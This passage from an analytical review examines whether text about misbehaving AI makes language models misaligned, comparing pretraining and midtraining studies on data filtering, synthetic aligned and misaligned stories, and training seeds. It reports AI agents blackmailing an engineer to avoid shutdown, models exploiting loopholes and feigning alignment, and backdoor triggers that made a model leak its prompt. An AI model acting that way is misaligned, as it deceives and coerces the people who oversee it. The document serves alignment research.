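| Leaked tests | Add test questions with answers, 4 to 144 times each | Accuracy up by 1 to 19 points |
| New knowledge | Add texts on invented subjects, adjusting the amount as training progresses | 25% of factual questions correct |
| Mathematical reasoning | Add 500,000 artificial problems | 51.5% of five-step problems correct, against 5.8% without the experiments |
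| Memorisation patterns | Add chats that end in rare, unlikely or random tokens | Rare tokens made chats easiest to detect |
| Verbatim completion | Remove every exact copy of 1,000 sequences | Model still completed 74.4% of them |
| Poisoning | Add two backdoors with different triggers | Model leaked its prompt or wrote gibberish |
| Watermarks | Add noise to the model's input for some text | Watermarks remained detectable |
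| Forgetting | Swap whole batches for similar ones | Prediction improved briefly, then the gain faded |
| News articles | Add articles, some repeated or split up | None reported |
| Replacement text | Swap in other text from the same corpus | None reported |

Some of these experiments compare how one model handles different passages. The experiment on leaked tests kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and added 17,000 others at different rates. The mathematics experiment instead compares the model with a baseline OLMo 2 model, trained from the same initial weights on the same batches but without any of the experiments.

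A gain of 46 points on five-step problems is far too large to be chance. On 11-step problems, which are longer than any in the training data, the two models solved 7.2 and 4.6 per cent. Bordt and Pawelczyk report a small but statistically significant ability to solve longer problems. This result is much less certain, because their error bars cover the choice of test problems, about 8,000 per level, but not the variation between training runs.

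Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies and reproduced all their main findings. This supports the design, but Bordt and Pawelczyk did not run each experiment alone on the same model, so they could not check whether sharing a run changed the size of the effects. Some effects did differ in size from the original studies. For example, the verbatim completion rate was 74.4 per cent rather than about 40 per cent, though the different models could explain that. Hubble's three single-risk models are a more direct check, because they repeat the same insertions separately.

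### A test before training

Bordt and Pawelczyk also devised a test for interference that takes less compute. For each experiment, they trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2 for 100 steps, with that experiment's data making up about 1 per cent of the text, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. If the experiments are independent, each should change only its own outcome.

The test was first applied to ten benchmarks to show that it can detect interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The test detected no significant effect of one experiment on another, and the results were similar at a later checkpoint and in models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. It could not include the verbatim completion experiment, which withholds text throughout training, because a short burst of training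 cannot imitate that.

The test could miss interference that builds up over 100,000 steps, or effects smaller than the normal fluctuation in scores. In the larger models, scores on the mathematics problems varied by about a point without any intervention. The experiments left the finished model's general ability almost unchanged, with 55.15 per cent accuracy on questions kept out of training, compared with 55.51 per cent for the baseline. Bordt and Pawelczyk still advise caution about combining experiments that target similar behaviours or change a large part of the corpus.

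### Recalling a story and becoming deceptive

Suppose a researcher takes 5,000 stories about machines that deceive their operators and inserts each one into the training data a random number of times, from 0 to 256. This design is well suited to testing whether the model recalls the name of the machine in each story, because it gives 5,000 outcomes, each with a randomly assigned number of insertions.

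Randomising documents within one training run can't show whether the stories made the model more deceptive. As with Pythia's shuffled batches, there is only one rate of deception for the whole model, so the stories left out of the training data cannot serve as controls. The researcher needs other models trained without any of the stories. If the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 2-point effect would take about 16 runs with the stories and 16 without.

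König and colleagues point out that, even for recall, comparing groups of passages within a run gives only an average effect. Speck and Shepard wanted to measure the effects of particular passages, so they compared whole runs, which required 32 models. Adding more passages to a single run makes the average more precise, but it also makes the corpus less like the one the researcher wanted to study.

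Some behaviours are easier to study because a particular cue triggers them. Each of Bordt and Pawelczyk's two backdoors had its own trigger, so they could test the same model with and without it. A researcher could study deception similarly by inventing 1,000 names for AI systems, randomly choosing which the inserted stories portray as deceptive and which as honest, and then having the model answer under each name. If the model deceived more often under the names portrayed as deceptive, the stories must have affected how it plays those characters. The stories might also have made the model more deceptive in general, but this comparison would not show a change that affected all 1,000 names equally.

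## Does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

The earlier examples used invented stories about deceptive machines, but people make the same claim about real models. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI agents from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's researchers blamed internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

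Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text describing misaligned AI systems makes models trained on it misaligned too. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people who build or use it. A base model learns how different kinds of speakers and characters behave, so when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant, it may behave the way AI systems do in its training text. *Alignment Pretraining* uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character.

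To attribute a finished assistant's behaviour to text about misbehaving AI, a researcher has to show that text about AI changes the base model, that the change depends on the negative portrayal and not just the subject, and that the change persists after post-training.

### What a count of AI-related text can establish

*Alignment Pretraining* used a blocklist to find text about AI in DCLM, its web corpus. The blocklist flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.88 per cent of the midtraining data. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer", were enough on their own to flag a document. The list also flagged any document that mentioned an AI, a robot or a similar entity and contained a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals".

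The count shows that text about AI is common in a web corpus, so nobody can dismiss the hypothesis by saying that models have no such text to learn from. But the count doesn't measure how much of that text portrays AI as treacherous. One flagged document, for example, was a news report about military ethics that described a robot for finding land mines. Like any single hit rate, the count also provides no evidence that the text affects behaviour.

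### Pretraining on four corpora

*Alignment Pretraining* therefore changed the corpus. It mainly compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Training one model took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s and cost roughly $35,000.

- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary corpus. Its pretraining checkpoint came from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*.
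- The filtered model trained on the corpus without the flagged documents. Randomly chosen repeats of the remaining documents filled the gap.
- A third model trained on the ordinary corpus plus stories about misaligned AI, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens in both stages.
- A fourth trained on the ordinary corpus plus the same share of stories about aligned AI.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, which they had Claude Opus 4.5 write from texts about AI safety. Of these, 2,671 were based on articles, essays and podcasts, and 1,503 on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values.

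Language models then wrote the stories from the article questions, averaging about 2,800 per question for each kind of AI. The stories included research papers, news reports, lectures, film summaries and fiction. In each one, an AI faced a situation similar to the one in the question and chose one of the two actions. The researchers generated no stories from the textbook questions.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, before and after post-training:

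| Model | Articles, base | Textbook, base | Articles, post-trained | Textbook, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned stories added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Aligned stories added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

Among the base models, removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned answers on article questions from 45 to 31 per cent, and adding aligned stories lowered it to 9 per cent. Adding misaligned stories raised it to 51 per cent but made no difference on the textbook questions.

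All four models went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference tuning on about 270,000 pairs of answers. Both stages included safety examples. Afterwards, the model with aligned stories still had the lowest rate of misaligned choices, but the model with misaligned stories now had a lower rate than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. The four models ranked in the same order with each of three system prompts, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation.

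Pretraining therefore still made a difference to the models, but the effect of misaligned stories reversed. The researchers suggest, as Li and colleagues did in their study of 4chan text, that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to remove in post-training.

### Early and late stories

The change of sign depended on when the stories entered training. In two further pairs of models, the researchers added about 500 million tokens of stories, a tenth of the original amount. One pair received them only in midtraining, and the other in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the very end. The misaligned rates on article questions, in per cent, were:

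| Timing of the stories | Misaligned, base | Aligned, base | Misaligned, post-trained | Aligned, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 50.8 | 9.2 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| Midtraining only | 67.2 | 6.0 | 44.6 | 24.2 |
| Extra final stage | 73.5 | 0.9 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| No stories | 44.7 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 34.9 |

Stories about misaligned AI had a much larger effect on the base model when they were added late in training than when ten times as many were spread over the whole of training. Models trained on the late stories still made more misaligned choices than the baseline after post-training. The late stories also raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40 per cent to 60 or 68 per cent. The midtraining comparison is the study's best evidence that such stories can make a base model choose misaligned actions, because both models started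 from the same pretraining checkpoint, so chance differences between two pretraining runs can't explain the gap.

An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on the Alignment Forum, shows the same pattern. The researchers added the misaligned stories only in midtraining, and the post-trained model again had a higher rate than the baseline, at 60 against 46 per cent. The draft also reported that some further fine-tuning on harmless questions and code undid the effects of post-training. That trend disappeared when the researchers used far more data, and they concluded that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

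### Four weaknesses in the inference

The filter removed text about AI whatever attitude each document took to it. The filtered model may have made fewer misaligned choices because it had fewer examples of misaligned AI to imitate. It may also have known too little about AI to see what an AI would gain from copying its own weights or deceiving a monitor. The researchers describe the model as probably ignorant of such considerations. On a personality test, its base version scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as Machiavellianism, and closer to random guessing, which they attribute to a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave. The drop from 45 to 31 per cent is therefore an estimate of the effect of replacing text about AI in general, and does not show how much of that effect came from replacing the negative text.

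Repeated documents made up about 9 per cent of the filtered model's pretraining text. Repetition alone seems unlikely to have lowered the misaligned rate by 14 points, but the study has no control model trained on a corpus with a random 9 per cent removed and replaced in the same way.

The published error bars of 1 or 2 points reflect variation across eight question formats, but not across training seeds, because the researchers could afford only one run per corpus. If rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the rise from 45 to 51 per cent would be at the edge of what chance could produce. The standard deviation would have to be about 5 points for the same to be true of the drop to 31 per cent, and more than 12 for the drop to 9 per cent. Seed variation is unlikely to explain the effect of aligned stories, because the misaligned rate stayed below 10 per cent in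 all six base models trained on them, with or without the filter and at whatever stage the stories were added.

It also matters that guessing scores 50 per cent, since every question appears with its options in both orders. The model with misaligned stories throughout training scored 51 per cent, which means it had no overall preference for misbehaviour. The unfiltered model, at 45 per cent, was not far from guessing either, and it had the strongest tendency to favour one position. Suppose position alone decided a fifth of its answers and it otherwise chose like the filtered model. Its rate would then be

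0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 31 ≈ 35 per cent

so position could account for about 4 of the 14 points between them. A fifth is a fairly generous assumption, as it corresponds to choosing the favoured position 60 per cent of the time, and most prompts stayed between 40 and 60 per cent.

Finally, the stories and the article questions share their plots. The textbook questions are a fairer test, but the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar themes. When the researchers instead added long fiction with a kind AI companion, such as a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, the benefit was much smaller than with the targeted stories. They suspect the main reason may be that the targeted stories were closer to the test, though many of the fiction's tokens also went to scenery and plot.

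### Separating stance from topic

Adding stories about misaligned AI gives the model more examples of misconduct, but also more text about AI, more text written by language models and more dilemmas. A comparison with the baseline therefore can't separate the effect of the misconduct from the effects of the other changes. The stories about aligned AI serve as a control because the AI behaves well in them and they share nearly everything else with the misaligned stories.

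Write Y_M for the misaligned rate after training on misaligned stories, Y_A for the rate after aligned stories and Y_0 for the rate with neither. The effect of stance is

Y_M − Y_A

and a rough measure of what the two kinds of story have in common is

(Y_M + Y_A) / 2 − Y_0

The second measure assumes that the two stances have equal and opposite effects, which may be false. The first requires only that the stories be well matched.

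For the post-trained models with stories throughout training, the rates for the two stances differed by 13.7 points, and their average was 14.9 points below the baseline. With stories only in midtraining, the rates differed by 20.4 points, and their average was within a point of the baseline. So stance mattered in both cases. The change of sign came either from something the two kinds of story shared when they appeared throughout training, or from the baseline, which was a separate pretraining run with a different data order.

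### OpenAI's larger model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak and colleagues tested the same stories on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They took three copies of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. One trained on 230,000 aligned stories (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned stories, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training. Their general abilities were about equal afterwards.

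On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned stories behaved best and the one trained on misaligned stories behaved worst, as the hypothesis predicts. The gaps were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*, and all three models did much better than the models in that paper. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the stories. Korbak and colleagues used seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to produce deception. On five of them, the two kinds of story had similar effects. The model trained on aligned stories did better on a blackmail scenario, and the model trained on misaligned stories did better on a set of ethical trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the model trained without stories on all seven tests. In agentic tests, including some that tempted the model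 to cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

If the stories' stance explained the chat results, the model trained on misaligned stories should have done worse than the one trained on none. OpenAI suggests that both sets of stories made alignment more salient to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit any benefit from 340 million extra tokens of synthetic text, because the third model received no substitute. A fourth model trained on stories about an unrelated subject would have helped separate these explanations. OpenAI also raises the possibility that models trained on stories about AI safety recognise safety tests more often and behave well for that reason.

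The two studies differ in many ways:

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion if late | 0.34 billion tokens |
| Share of text at that stage | 1%, or 50% in the extra final stage | 100% |
| Timing | Throughout, midtraining or final stage | After pretraining |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, with safety examples | Conversations and reinforcement learning, without safety training |
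| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests |
| Runs per corpus | One | One |

The studies don't contradict each other, since they agree on the direction of the effect on the only test they share. The amount and timing of the text are poor explanations for OpenAI's smaller gaps, because the extra final stage in *Alignment Pretraining* used a similar number of tokens at a similar point and left a 30-point gap after post-training. Reinforcement learning, model size and the chance to reason before answering are more plausible explanations, but we can't tell from these studies which of them mattered.

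OpenAI's results are good evidence that these particular stories, added late, don't have a large and consistent effect on realistic tests after heavy reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about ordinary web text, because a model trains on web text from the beginning and because synthetic stories may affect it differently.

### Is pretraining a minor influence?

Because of this hypothesis, some people ask writers to stop publishing scenarios in which AI takes over. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects that request. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it gives three main reasons for thinking that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's alignment.

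Claude 4 mostly acted like the helpful character that Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Unwanted habits in current assistants, such as flattery, look more like products of what post-training rewarded. The group also expects reinforcement learning on hard tasks to take up a growing share of computing power and to teach models to pursue success at the expense of their instructions. They think a training stage's share of computing power is probably related to its influence on a model's values, but say they know of no formal argument for this.

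The third reason is an experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained Claude on invented documents that described it as constantly exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and Claude became more likely to do so. But post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect. The experiment also used fine-tuning, which AI Futures Project thinks affects a model far more than similar text scattered through a pretraining corpus.

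Readers of the post replied that a model may fall back on imitating characters from its pretraining data when a situation differs enough from those in post-training. For example, an assistant that learns flattery from its raters might go on to encourage delusions because false friends in fiction do so. Another reader suggested that a misaligned model could feign good behaviour during post-training to protect its existing goals. AI Futures Project answered that, for this to happen, the model would need to be able to plan and act on goals by the end of pretraining, and they expect models to learn this mostly from reinforcement learning, though they conceded that there could be complications.

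Most of the examples from current assistants come from ordinary conversations, which post-training covers well, so they are weak evidence against the first reply. The term "minority influence" is also problematic, because if a corpus affects behaviour only in situations that post-training doesn't cover, its share of the influence depends on which situations a researcher counts.

The post's other argument is stronger. A single new story makes little difference because the corpus already contains thousands of stories about good and bad machines. But the effect of adding one document is a different estimand from the effect of removing all such text, and the first could be close to zero even if the second were large.

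### When post-training leaves a gap

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training overrides earlier documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has more than 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional trading company whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of choosing a crew, in which the charter and the pursuit of profit always led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Changing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) to favour profit lowered this to 13 per cent.

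After training on those 164 examples, the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change. When the researchers used a smaller Gemma model and replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the charter documents raised rule-following by only 8 points over a control, compared with 34 points in the fine-tuning experiment.

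These results support the AI Futures Project's view when post-training addresses the behaviour, even minimally. They also support the reply to that view, because the documents determined what the model did when the examples left the choice open. In another experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model.

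Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail results to a gap of this kind. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety examples were chats, and few showed an agent using software tools. They argue that in an agentic scenario, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. The model behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, which suggests that the effects of safety training were partly tied to the Claude character.

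They then trained models on synthetic documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AI systems. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

This is the strongest evidence that documents about AI can change behaviour in realistic tests and that the change can last. It doesn't establish that negative text caused the blackmail, because Kutasov and colleagues never removed any such text, and an added document can correct a behaviour whatever its origin. They also had no neutral or opposite stories, so they couldn't separate the effect of the stories' stance from that of their topic. Post-training on three million tokens of chats in which Claude advised users on ethical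 dilemmas also lowered the average misaligned rate on three such tests, from 22 to about 1 per cent. That fits a gap in safety training but doesn't show what filled the gap.

### Misbehaving people and misbehaving machines

None of these experiments tests whether a model can learn the same conduct from stories about people. *Social Priors* suggests that it can. It fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on documents describing people who use AI to exploit others, and a second copy on misaligned-AI text from *Alignment Pretraining*. Each fine-tuned copy then joined four unmodified copies in a simulated fishery, where five agents share a lake and overfishing destroys the stock.

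None of the 15 groups using the model trained on documents about exploitative people kept the lake alive for 12 months. With the model trained on documents about misaligned AI, 5 of 15 groups did, and with the one trained on descriptions of kind users, 14 of 15 did. Groups of models without any of this training always succeeded. The result for exploitative people also held when the researchers rewrote the documents to suppress descriptions of how assistants behave.

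Text about misaligned AI can affect behaviour in a task quite unlike a multiple-choice question, but text about bad people had at least as strong an effect. The experiment trained a finished assistant on high doses of each kind of text, and the two sets of documents differ in much more than their characters. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model has to identify with the AI in a story to learn from it.

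### Runs that would separate the explanations

The positive results mostly show what happens when researchers add selected documents, and the negative results show that later training can overwhelm the effect of those documents. The dispute about web data is over text already there that portrays AI badly, and the only experiment that removed this text also removed all other text about AI.

A better experiment would start with three corpora: the full one, one with negative portrayals of AI removed, and one with an equal amount of neutral text about AI removed. New documents on other subjects would replace the removed text. One copy of each base model would then get post-training with safety examples for chats only, and another copy would get post-training that also covers agents using tools. If self-fulfilling misalignment explains the blackmail, removing the negative text should reduce it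 more than removing the neutral text, at least after the chat-only version. If the AI Futures Project is right, the choice of corpus should make little difference after either version of post-training.

Nobody has measured how much rates on these tests vary between seeds. If they varied by 2 points, detecting a 5-point effect would take about three runs per corpus. Nine runs would cost around $315,000 at the price of the 6.9-billion-parameter models, but models of that size can't carry out agentic tasks, so the experiment would need larger models and cost much more.

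An experiment that needs less compute could start, as OpenAI's did, with a model that has already finished pretraining. One pair of story sets would keep the plots of the misaligned stories and differ only in the main character, an AI in one set and a human employee in the other. In a second, matching pair, the AI and the employee would behave well. A third pair, about an unrelated subject, would show the effect of synthetic text itself. If stories about misbehaving employees made the model misbehave as much as stories about misbehaving AI did, removing the stories about AI would leave most of the cause in the corpus.
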